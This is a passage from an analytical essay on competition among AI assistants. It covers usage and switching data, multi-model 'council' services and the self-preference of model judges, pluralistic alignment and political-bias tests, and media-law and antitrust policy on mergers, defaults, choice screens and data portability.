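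Measures of activity disagree even more. Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes a September estimate in which no rival reached 10%. That estimate combined website visits with mobile app sessions, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Similarweb's figures for website visits alone, cited by International Business Times, gave Claude 11.7% in October and Gemini about 25% in the autumn. The September estimate counts every time someone opens the ChatGPT app, while the website figures leave out app use.

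| What the figure counts (all 2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US users who used it in the past month, June | 86% | 77% | 34% | Zou |
| US users who call it their main assistant, June | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
| Share of users worldwide, May | 46% | 28% | 10% | PYMNTS |
| Share of prompts, June | 50% | 30% | 11% | Guaglione |
| Share of web and app sessions, September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
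| US consumers who pay for it, April | 2.4% | not given | 0.5% | Egan and colleagues |

The companies' own totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. OpenAI now reports about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reports more than 1 billion monthly users for Gemini. A person who opens each of them once a month is included in Gemini's total every month, but in ChatGPT's total only about one week in four.

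### Do people ask two assistants the same question?

A person can use several assistants by replacing one with another, by giving them different tasks, or by asking two of them the same question. Only the last lets her compare their answers directly.

Switching is common. In surveys by Recon Analytics, between 5% and 7% of AI users have changed their main tool each month since December 2025. The monthly rate is 9% among people who use AI several times a day and 3% among those who use it a few times a month, so a minority of users probably accounts for many of the switches. The share who switch at least once a year is therefore probably lower than the half or so that would result if everyone had the same 6% chance of switching each month. About 90% of switchers who answered a follow-up question still used their old tool as their second or third choice.

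App-store data fit this pattern. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, in which major launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category and took few users directly from rivals. If the patient moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, she will probably keep access to ChatGPT. But she won't find out where the two disagree about her knee unless she asks them both.

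Dividing tasks among assistants is also common. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for at least two of the survey's six kinds of task. Claude, for example, handled a third of coding tasks despite its 7% share overall. People who divide tasks this way often still have only one adviser on each subject. If the patient writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about her health, no other assistant is checking what ChatGPT tells her about surgery. Firms that buy access to models behave similarly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms were using several models but most concentrated their use on one.

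Neither Zou's survey nor the card data measure how often people ask two assistants the same question. The PYMNTS survey comes closest. For learning and self-improvement, 70% of respondents used ChatGPT and 60% used Gemini. If both percentages cover the same people, as the article suggests, at least 30% used both. By the same calculation, at least 23% used both for planning travel and at least 20% for managing money. But these categories are broad, and someone might ask ChatGPT about mortgages and Gemini about pensions without ever comparing the two assistants.

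Laboratory evidence suggests that comparing answers is much rarer than this overlap. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, most participants never asked for a second opinion, even though it was one click away. Companies that record people's prompts with their consent, as Comscore appears to, may already have the data to settle the question. They could count how often a person sends nearly the same question to two assistants within an hour, and check whether this happens more for medical decisions than for recipes.

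### What holds people to one assistant

Some reasons for staying with one assistant involve a switching cost, which is the money, time, habits or stored personal context a person would lose by moving to another. Other reasons are only about saving effort. A person who stays just for convenience would lose nothing by switching, so she can still leave a provider she comes to distrust.

**Habit** mildly discourages switching. The patient knows how to phrase requests to her assistant and where to find old conversations, and she would need a few days to learn another. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* reports that most consumers still default to ChatGPT when given a choice, and that it leads in brand recall. A first assistant may also set the standard for later ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed active AI users and found that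 those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another assistant. Habit could explain that gap, but so could selection, since people who liked ChatGPT from the start had less reason to look elsewhere.

Staying with one assistant also keeps people from learning what the others are like. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some users may have chosen Claude because they already trusted it. But if using Claude creates even part of that trust, people who have settled on another assistant will tend to underrate Claude.

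**Defaults** mainly save effort. Among people who use dedicated AI platforms, PYMNTS found that 73% of Android users used Gemini, compared with 49% of Apple users, and attributed the gap largely to Gemini's default placement on Google's Android. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as income. In offices, employers often choose the assistant. In Zou's survey, people had bought only 28% of the paid Copilot plans for themselves, and the rest came from an employer or school. Although 35% of people had used Copilot in the past month, only 4% called it their main assistant. A default seems better at getting people to try an assistant than at making them rely on it. The voter can install a rival on his Android phone in a minute, but he may have no say at work.

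**Price** discourages people from subscribing to two assistants at once, but switching costs little. At the usual $20 a month, a second subscription would raise the patient's annual bill from $240 to $480, whereas switching monthly plans would cost her at most the unused part of a month. She can also use free versions of several assistants, but these often run weaker models than the paid versions, so she may compare a good adviser with a poorer one and needlessly doubt the good one.

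Few people appear to pay for two assistants. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 40,857 Americans who were paying only for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 and 2,439 who were also paying for Claude, or about 6% of the total. After six months, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had paid for both. Some people may pay for both only while they switch from one to the other.

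**Stored memory** can make switching assistants much harder, and the difficulty grows with use. After eighteen months, the patient's assistant may know about her blood clot, the painkillers that upset her stomach and the exercises she has already tried. If she switches, she has to explain all this again or transfer it. Data portability rules could make the transfer easier. Users want long-term memory. It was the second most common request, after image and video generation, when Awan and colleagues asked what was missing from people's preferred assistants.

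Zou's survey also asked people how much switching costs kept them with their main assistant. Even the lowest average rating, from people who mainly used Gemini, was 2.9 on a five-point scale, which is some evidence that switching costs aren't negligible. But memory is less of an obstacle to getting a second opinion than to switching permanently. For a question about her knee, the patient can write down the relevant history in one paragraph, and the second assistant won't rely on the first one's mistaken notes.

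**Links to mail and files** start as a way to save effort. In early 2026 Google began to connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search through a feature called Personal Intelligence. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) discusses the feature as a possible way to keep customers. An assistant with access to the patient's mail can find the surgeon's letter for her. If another assistant can connect to the same accounts, switching takes her only as long as granting permission. Switching becomes harder if rivals get worse access, and Google has an obvious interest in making its assistant work best with its own services.

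**Agents**, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may be the hardest to switch. Küsters and Kullas describe such personalised systems as the next frontier of competition. An agent that books a patient's physiotherapy, orders her prescriptions and pays for them needs access to several accounts and standing instructions about what it may do. PYMNTS found that a third of consumers would prefer to link a digital wallet directly to an AI platform for purchases. To change agents, the patient would have to set all of this up again and trust the new one with her money.

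Agents also make using two assistants less attractive. A patient can benefit from asking two assistants the same question, but she doesn't want both of them to book her operation. She could still ask one for advice and have another carry out her decision. The risk is that she lets the booking agent also decide whether she needs surgery, because it already has her records and calendar open. This is a forecast, and the surveys and card data mostly describe assistants used for conversation.

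### The day Facebook went down

People who rely on one service may have trouble leaving even when dozens of others are available. An accidental social media outage shows how much prior experience can matter. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta, went offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, followed minute by minute how people in the United States and Spain spent their time, using records from devices they had agreed to let researchers track.

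During the outage, other social media and messaging services gained the most, but people also turned to streaming, calls and news, and a substantial part of the time moved off their devices altogether. Nearly all of the movement to other services came from people who already used alternatives, who moved at roughly ten times the rate of people who didn't. Some of the change lasted among the heaviest users of Meta's services, and Meta's share of their time fell further over the next four weeks. Valet suggests that people had stayed partly because they knew too little about the alternatives, and that they learned something from the outage.

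The analogy with assistants is loose. A person who leaves WhatsApp needs her friends to be on the other service, while the patient can use a new assistant that nobody she knows has heard of. Switching assistants should therefore be easier than switching social networks. The tenfold difference also doesn't prove that experience with alternatives caused people to move, since those who already used several services may have been more adventurous. Somebody who expected WhatsApp to return by evening also had little reason to learn a new app.

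Still, the study gives a reason to have a spare assistant, even if the patient rarely uses it. If her usual one fails, or she reads that its provider has been slanting medical answers, she already has an account elsewhere and knows roughly how good the alternative is. By this standard, the many people in Zou's survey who used both ChatGPT and Gemini are better prepared than their loyalty to one main assistant suggests.

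### Does high turnover show that choice is alive?

On the most optimistic reading of the market, users are barely tied to their providers. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of participants had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are "negligible", since a user can just open another browser tab. Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, likewise stresses that prices are falling fast and that rivals keep overtaking market leaders. The CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but ChatGPT's share of prompts fell by 20 percentage points in six months, which is hard to reconcile with users being locked in.

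Egan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers were still with it after a year, and switching rose around major model releases. The researchers estimate that consumers are very sensitive to price and that their preference for particular providers is weak compared with their preference for AI in general. Two of the researchers advise Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, and one of them is a paid consultant to it, but this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate how often people leave.

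The survey by Awan and colleagues is much weaker support. They recruited participants mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and the 82% comes from 170 people, most of whom used AI daily. They also inferred low switching costs from people's use of several assistants, without measuring what people lose by switching. When they asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price rise, 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI tools.

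Those answers suggest that someone who cancels a subscription hasn't necessarily left the provider, since she may keep using the free version with her saved memories and old conversations intact. Descriptions of turnover may also differ more than the behaviour itself. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites data from the bank PNC showing that subscriptions last seven months on average, which PNC takes as a sign that they are "getting stickier". If subscribers cancelled at a steady rate, that average would leave only about 16% after a year, even fewer than Egan and colleagues found. The true figure is probably higher, because an average that includes subscriptions still running will understate how long they last.

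On balance, the evidence suggests that most users could leave their assistant in 2026 without losing much. This protects them from a provider whose faults they can see. PYMNTS describes a spike in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February. In the same month, Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart after Anthropic had publicly declined a similar contract. Users learned about both decisions from the news, and some acted on them.

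Slanted or flattering answers are harder to notice, and there is less evidence that people leave because of them. When Awan and colleagues asked about the most frustrating limits of AI assistants, 38 of 170 responses were about invented facts and only 5 were about assistants that agreed with users when they should have corrected them. People switch more around new releases, which suggests that they move for better capabilities.

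High turnover may even go along with less comparison. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but had become less so as each provider's assistant learned to do more. They attribute this to a second service adding less for someone who already has a similar one. That makes sense if the patient wants a tool to read a scan or draft a letter, since one good assistant is enough. If she wants to catch mistakes, two assistants with the same abilities can still be worth having, as long as they fail on different questions. But she can't see that benefit on a list of features, and the second assistant will seem like a waste of $20 on most days because both would give her the same correct answer.

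## Can one service supply the variety by itself?

The patient may not want a second subscription, and even if she bought one, she would have to ask her question twice. A multi-model service can spare her this trouble by sending one question to several models and showing or merging their answers. Alternatively, a developer can train a single assistant to present several reasonable views in each answer.

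### How a council answers a question

VentureBeat described the three steps of Karpathy's LLM Council and its original settings. The program first sends the question to four models (GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Grok 4 from xAI) without showing any of them the others' answers. It then removes the models' names from the answers and asks each model to rank them for accuracy and insight. Finally, a chairing model (Gemini 3) receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes a single answer. Users can still open the separate answers in tabs.

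Microsoft has sold two versions of this idea since March 2026 as part of Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. Gaurav Anand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) describes both. In Critique, one model plans the research, searches and writes a draft, and a second model reviews and improves it. Microsoft's help pages name GPT as the writer and Claude as the reviewer. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report. A judge model then adds a cover letter explaining where the reports agree, where they differ and which findings appear in only one.

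Critique is the default, while Council requires a paid licence, an administrator who allows Anthropic's models, and a place in an early-access programme, according to Microsoft. Steve Gustavson, who leads design at Microsoft, told GeekWire that the company wants "a diversity of opinions", but he doubted that the average user needs to know which models are running. His view is sensible for someone who just wants a good report, but if Claude replaced a paragraph favouring surgery with one favouring exercise, the patient would never learn that the two models had disagreed about her knee.

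### The single adviser returns

Whoever runs the service chooses the models. Microsoft already holds a stake in, or has agreed to invest in, the companies behind both members of its Council. Microsoft also decides when to change the models, and in November 2026 it added two new OpenAI models to Copilot (Microsoft's *Available today* (2026)). A single service is also a single point of failure. LLM Council reaches all four of its models through one broker, OpenRouter, so a fault there would cut the patient off from all of them.

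The model that judges or merges the answers has even more influence. In their judging test, Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated weaker models. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were incorrect. A chairing model that worked this way would always pick the answer that matched its own, so the council would be exactly as accurate as the chair alone. Real chairs also read the other models' arguments, which may change the result.

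Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that had no answer key. Nine models judged whether 39 models had correctly answered 8,707 hard exam questions in their own words. The researchers measured how alike each judge and each candidate were from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

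The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If each is right on 70% of four-option questions, they should both be right 49% of the time and share a wrong answer 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If two models with those accuracies actually agree 64% of the time, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the models they judged. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model actually got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Jo and colleagues' objection about question difficulty also applies to this measure, but it matters less when comparing pairs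 of models that answered the same questions.

Those were models from 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. When the researchers showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank by less than a tenth of a place. Hiding names, as LLM Council does, therefore does not remove the bias. The models probably favour a familiar style or way of reasoning. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that the judges disagreed but not which of them was right.

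A model can overrate its own answer and still rank it near the bottom, as both Qwen models did in the study by Ansari and colleagues. Karpathy's models could therefore have overrated their own answers, even though he noticed that they often ranked a rival's higher. They also consistently praised GPT-5.1, which he found too wordy, while he preferred Gemini. Ansari and colleagues likewise found that longer answers ranked higher, with a doubling in length moving an answer up about 1.3 places.

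*CAREBench* (2026), which grades how models respond to risks to children, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. A service can also reduce favouritism by ignoring each model's ranking of its own answer and by choosing a chair from a company with no other model on the panel. But *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which used judges from four families of older open models, found that judges favoured their own family by 3 to 8 percentage points even though none judged its own answers. Changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner more than half of the time, so a service that used such judges could help a model by listing its answer first.

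The same problem affects evidence about the services. Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7 points higher than the best published system on a set of 100 research tasks. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and an OpenAI model writes Critique's drafts, while the rival ran on Claude, so some of the lead may come from bias towards OpenAI's models. Critique also beat Microsoft's single-model version of Researcher. That comparison is more convincing if the single model was also one of OpenAI's.

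### What merging loses

Councils can still improve answers considerably. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues adapted Karpathy's code and tested it on 100 written cases of eye disease (*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, 2026). A council of four leading models made the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members working alone. The share of answers that could have harmed a patient fell from 22.5% to 10%. Two models from outside the councils graded the responses using answers written by eye specialists.

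This comparison is with the average member, so a patient who already uses the best one has less to gain. GPT-5.2 Pro on its own gave more complete treatment plans than the council it belonged to. The councils were also better at removing bad advice than at adding missing advice. Across the study's three councils, answers that were harmful only because they left something out fell from about 14% to 10%, while other harmful answers fell from 17% to 6%. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may discard findings that its members don't agree on.

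Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions. Grok 4.6 organised their answers into notes and then wrote a merged answer from the notes. A fifth model checked every answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The merged answers included 99% of the points that all three models had covered, 86% of those that two had covered, and 51% of those that only one had covered. Merging in one step, without the notes, kept only 44% of the points in that last group.

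If only one assistant tells the patient that her earlier blood clot makes surgery riskier, a merged answer might therefore have only about an even chance of including that warning, which is the kind of point she wanted a second opinion for. Merging can also make an answer vaguer. On a question about insurance for investigative journalists, two of the models dealt fully with whether the budget was large enough, but the merged answer kept repeating that this was uncertain. On a question about New Zealand's steel market, the merged answer combined one model's employment figures with another's advice on handling missing data, and scored higher than any of the three models alone. Overall, merged answers scored 71.0 out of 100 and Claude alone scored 70.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

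Showing the answers side by side avoids these losses but takes time to read. Claude's answers in that study averaged over 5,000 words, so reading two would take about 45 minutes. Many people will read only a cover letter like the one in Microsoft's Council, and then what they see again depends on one model. Perplexity's Model Council is also a compromise, in which a separate model merges three answers into one and marks where they diverge, according to CIOL.

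*LLMartini* (2025) describes a more flexible design. The program merges passages on which the models agree and highlights the rest, and the user can switch between the models' versions or hide them. This draws attention to the differences, but it also presents agreement as a sign of reliability, which is misleading when the models share a mistake. *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) points out that merging also often hides where a claim came from. The patient could then count two models' answers as separate support when both relied on the same page.

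The better format probably depends on the question. If she wants to know how long people usually take to recover from surgery, a merged answer is fine. If she is choosing a treatment, she should open the original answers and use the summary as an index to them. The small study by Swoopes and colleagues gives this some support, since participants welcomed disagreement more on questions that asked for advice.

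### One assistant, several views

One model from one company can act as a whole council. *Using an AI “Council” to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* gives a method, which Toback credits largely to ChatGPT, for having one assistant play an analyst, a sceptic, an evidence checker and other roles. The roles have to state their disagreements before the assistant writes a conclusion. The sceptic may raise an objection that the first answer skipped, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. That limit matters less for the bus tax, because a single model can know the main arguments on both sides, though it may not present them without a special request.

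Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), describe three ways to train a model to serve people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views people treat as acceptable in public debate. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The voter would read the case for people without cars, the case for shoppers on low incomes and perhaps a case for funding the buses some other way.

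A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint the user requests, so the voter could ask how someone who worries most about shoppers would see the tax. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some chosen population would. If 60% of the town favoured the tax, the model would favour it in 60% of conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the voter, who has one conversation, would hear only one side.

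The Overton version is the closest substitute for a panel of advisers. It takes no extra effort from the user, and it reaches people who would never look for another view, such as most participants in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. But it suits questions of value better than questions of fact. If the evidence clearly favours exercise for the patient's knee, giving surgery equal space would mislead her.

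### Do assistants treat both sides alike?

Developers have begun to test their assistants for political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair took opposite political sides, for example asking why the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Using a Claude model as the grader again raises the concern about favouritism, but Claude did not come first, and GPT-5's grades matched the Claude grader's on 92% of the pairs.

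A second measure in the same test, how often an answer acknowledged opposing arguments, is closer to what Sorensen and colleagues had in mind. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 28%. An assistant can therefore treat both camps equally well while showing each person mostly their own side. If the voter asks for the case for the bus tax and his neighbour asks for the case against it, each may get an excellent answer without learning what the other read.

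OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more than the other, inflaming the user's position, dismissing it, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions but were more biased on emotional ones, especially strongly liberal ones. A voter who is already angry about the tax is therefore more likely to get a slanted answer.

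OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share could be much higher among political answers. If one answer in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, and their scores may differ. Anthropic released its test publicly, so outsiders can repeat it.

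### Who decides which views count?

Both tests compare the treatment of views that the developer thought to include. They can show that an assistant gives Democrats and Republicans equal space, but not that it left out a third position. In the voter's town, 12% of people might want to pay for the buses with a parking charge instead. The voter will read about the parking charge if the developer counts a view as reasonable when 10% of the population holds it, but not if the threshold is 20%. The developer also has to decide whether the relevant population is the town, the country or the world. Each of these choices may be defensible, but the voter sees none of them. He may be less likely to notice a gap in an answer that presents several views than in one that openly takes a side.

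A multi-model service and a pluralistic assistant protect against different failures. The service helps when one model makes an error or omission that the others don't, provided that the merging step keeps what the others got right. The pluralistic assistant helps when a user would otherwise hear only one side of a question about values. It does little about factual errors because all its views come from the same training.

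Neither protects users from the company that runs it. Suppose the owners of the voter's usual service want the bus tax to fail. They could instruct the chairing model to drop the best argument for the tax, or train a pluralistic assistant to leave it off the list. The answer would still look balanced. A separately controlled assistant can expose the omission if it is free of those owners' instructions, even if it is no cleverer or fairer. It may not catch errors that both assistants picked up in training.

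The voter doesn't need to consult both assistants about everything. Now and then he could ask each of them, in separate chats, for the strongest arguments on each side of a question and compare the lists. He can check a side-by-side service by putting the same question directly to one of the models it uses and comparing the answers. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single missing argument proves little. If the missing arguments keep favouring the same side, he has good reason to suspect the service.

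## What could policy do to keep the choice of advisers real?

The same question came up with newspapers long before AI assistants. In the early 1940s the Associated Press, a news agency that American newspapers owned jointly, let its members keep local rivals from joining. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that this broke competition law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources".

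The ruling let more newspapers print the same agency's reports, which helped rival papers survive but may also have made their pages more alike. In *Deconstructing the Diversity Principle* (1999), the communications scholar Philip Napoli distinguished three kinds of diversity. Source diversity concerns who owns the outlets, content diversity the range of views they offer, and exposure diversity what people actually read or watch.

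### Owners, views and what people see

Suppose two towns have the same two AI assistants, which have different owners and different views on a bus tax. Everyone in the first town consults both, while in the second town half the people use one and half use the other. Ownership, available views and market shares are the same in both towns, but nobody in the second town sees the other side's case. Voters can weigh only the reasons that reach them, so exposure to both views matters most for their judgment.

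In a September 2020 experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. Through this exposure, the viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their opinions changed. CNN had been available to them all along, and most went back to Fox when the payments stopped.

European media law takes some account of audiences. German law presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over opinion if its channels reach 30% of viewing, however many other channels exist. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to assess how large media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. Both laws were written for media companies with editors, so they fit AI assistants poorly. American rules have focused more on ownership, and in 2021 the Supreme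 Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to relax several of them.

Studies of how media ownership affects content have had mixed results. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found that after Congress loosened radio ownership limits in 1996, mergers reduced the number of stations but increased the variety of formats relative to that number. An owner with two stations in a city has little reason to run the same format on both. But Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that television stations bought by the Sinclair group in 2017 covered more national and less local politics, shifted their coverage to the right, and lost few viewers.

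Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied American newspapers of the 1920s and estimated that competition increased the range of political views on offer. They also found that households preferred papers that shared their politics. Ownership rules can therefore protect the range of views available, but they don't make anyone read more than one. Most of the policies proposed for AI assistants have the same limit.

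### Mergers and minority stakes

Merger review is the most direct way to keep developers separate. If the company that makes the patient's first assistant bought the company that makes her second, it could shut down one assistant or run both on the same model. A regulator can block the purchase or attach conditions to it.

The main difficulty is that AI companies often form close ties without a full takeover. EU merger law generally applies only when one company gains control of another. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also review deals that give an investor "material influence". In the US, the Clayton Act covers share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, even for a minority stake.

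Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI tested the British rule. In March 2025, after more than a year, the CMA decided that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control of it. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of an assistant called Pi, as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. That reasoning makes sense if the concern is price, but a small assistant with unusual training might matter more for the variety of advice than its market share suggests.

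*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, reports that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups. In the drug industry, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own. AI companies may behave differently, but the finding gives regulators a reason to ask what will happen to an acquired model as well as to the company's customers.

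Küsters and Kullas argue that investigations lasting three to five years are too slow for a market in which the leaders can change several times before a decision. They propose reviewing large AI partnerships faster and assessing the market monthly, partly through automation. Faster review would help keep AI providers under separate ownership, but it would not stop two independent companies from training on the same data or rewarding the same flattering tone in their models.

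### Paying to be the first choice

A developer can also shut out rivals by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its product the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through such deals. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He let Google keep paying for defaults, but later limited those contracts to one year. Both Google and the Justice Department appealed.

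A phone maker that takes Google's money can therefore also install a rival assistant, but the rival may have to outbid Google for the best position. The remedy covers only how Google distributes its products, so it wouldn't make assistants that share a model, such as Siri and Gemini, more independent.

The main European precedent is the European Commission's 2018 decision to fine Google for practices that included making phone makers install Search and Chrome if they wanted its app store. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion eight years later, on 2 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*. In the UK, the CMA has left payments for defaults out of its current proposal on user choice while it considers the American judgment.

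In an experiment with American desktop users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues changed people's default search engine from Google to Bing (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2025). Many never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention. Deals that make an assistant the default can therefore strongly affect which one people start with. But a ban on such deals will not by itself make people attentive, because somebody still has to choose the default.

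### What choice screens have achieved

A choice screen removes the default by making people pick from a list when they set up a device. Choice screens have not broken up the search market. The CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that a large majority of British users have picked Google every month since April 2020, when Android phones already had a choice screen. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites an analysis in which choice screens in the EU reduced Google's share by less than 2%.

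Russia had a different result. Google introduced a choice screen there in 2017 after an antitrust case, and the Russian search engine Yandex gained market share. Yandex was already well known and worked well in Russian, so many people probably wanted it but the default had held them back. A screen can help people act on a preference they already have, but it may not create one. Screens can also fail. Microsoft had to offer Europeans a choice of browsers from 2010 to 2014, but a software bug kept the screen from working for 14 months.

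Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports this reading. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But a third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. People seem to have underrated Bing because they hadn't used it, much as people who have never used Claude tend to trust it less than its users do.

The CMA has proposed a version of this idea, a screen that would appear at least once a year and list about 12 search services in random order, some chosen for popularity and others at random. Users could "test-drive" one for a limited time before deciding. If they changed their default, Google could not respond by asking whether they wanted to switch back. The CMA plans to judge the screen by whether people know about the alternatives and engage with the choice, since someone who considers the options and picks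 Google has still made a choice. That is a fair standard for autonomy, but a screen could meet it without changing the market.

It is unclear whether the British choice screen would include AI assistants. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) said that it might. The later proposal would admit only services that offer general search as a core part of their business and that a significant share of users regard as search services. OpenAI (2026) objected that ChatGPT uses search results in much the same way as Google's AI features, which the CMA does count as search, and asked for simpler criteria. OpenAI would benefit from a place on the screen, but its point about consistency is good. According to the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, a publisher asked whether the screen would still work as assistants move from the browser into the device.

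By 17 June 2026 the CMA had imposed three requirements on Google, but not the choice screen, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, can require choice screens for virtual assistants, but none of the Google services the Commission designated in 2023 was an assistant. In the US, Judge Mehta declined to order any choice screens.

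Even with a perfect choice screen, people would pick one service and be left with a single adviser. A regulator that wants to protect users' judgment could instead require devices to let people choose a first and a second assistant, with a button that sends the second their original question without the first assistant's answer. Nobody has tested such a button at scale.

### Taking a history elsewhere

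Portability rules let people take their data with them when they leave a provider. The best evidence for these rules comes from mobile phones. In 2003, American customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they changed networks. Minjung Park found that mobile prices fell afterwards, with the largest reductions for heavy users. Companies had to treat existing customers better because leaving had become easier.

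A chat history is harder to move than a phone number. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, so Küsters and Kullas slightly overstate the problem when they write that people can't export their conversations and context from one AI provider to another. But a file of old chats is of limited use if the next assistant can't interpret it. The download may also omit any conclusions the assistant has drawn about the patient, such as that she dislikes risk.

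EU data protection law already gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, and to have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. California law gives residents a similar right. It is less clear how far either law covers what an assistant has inferred about a user.

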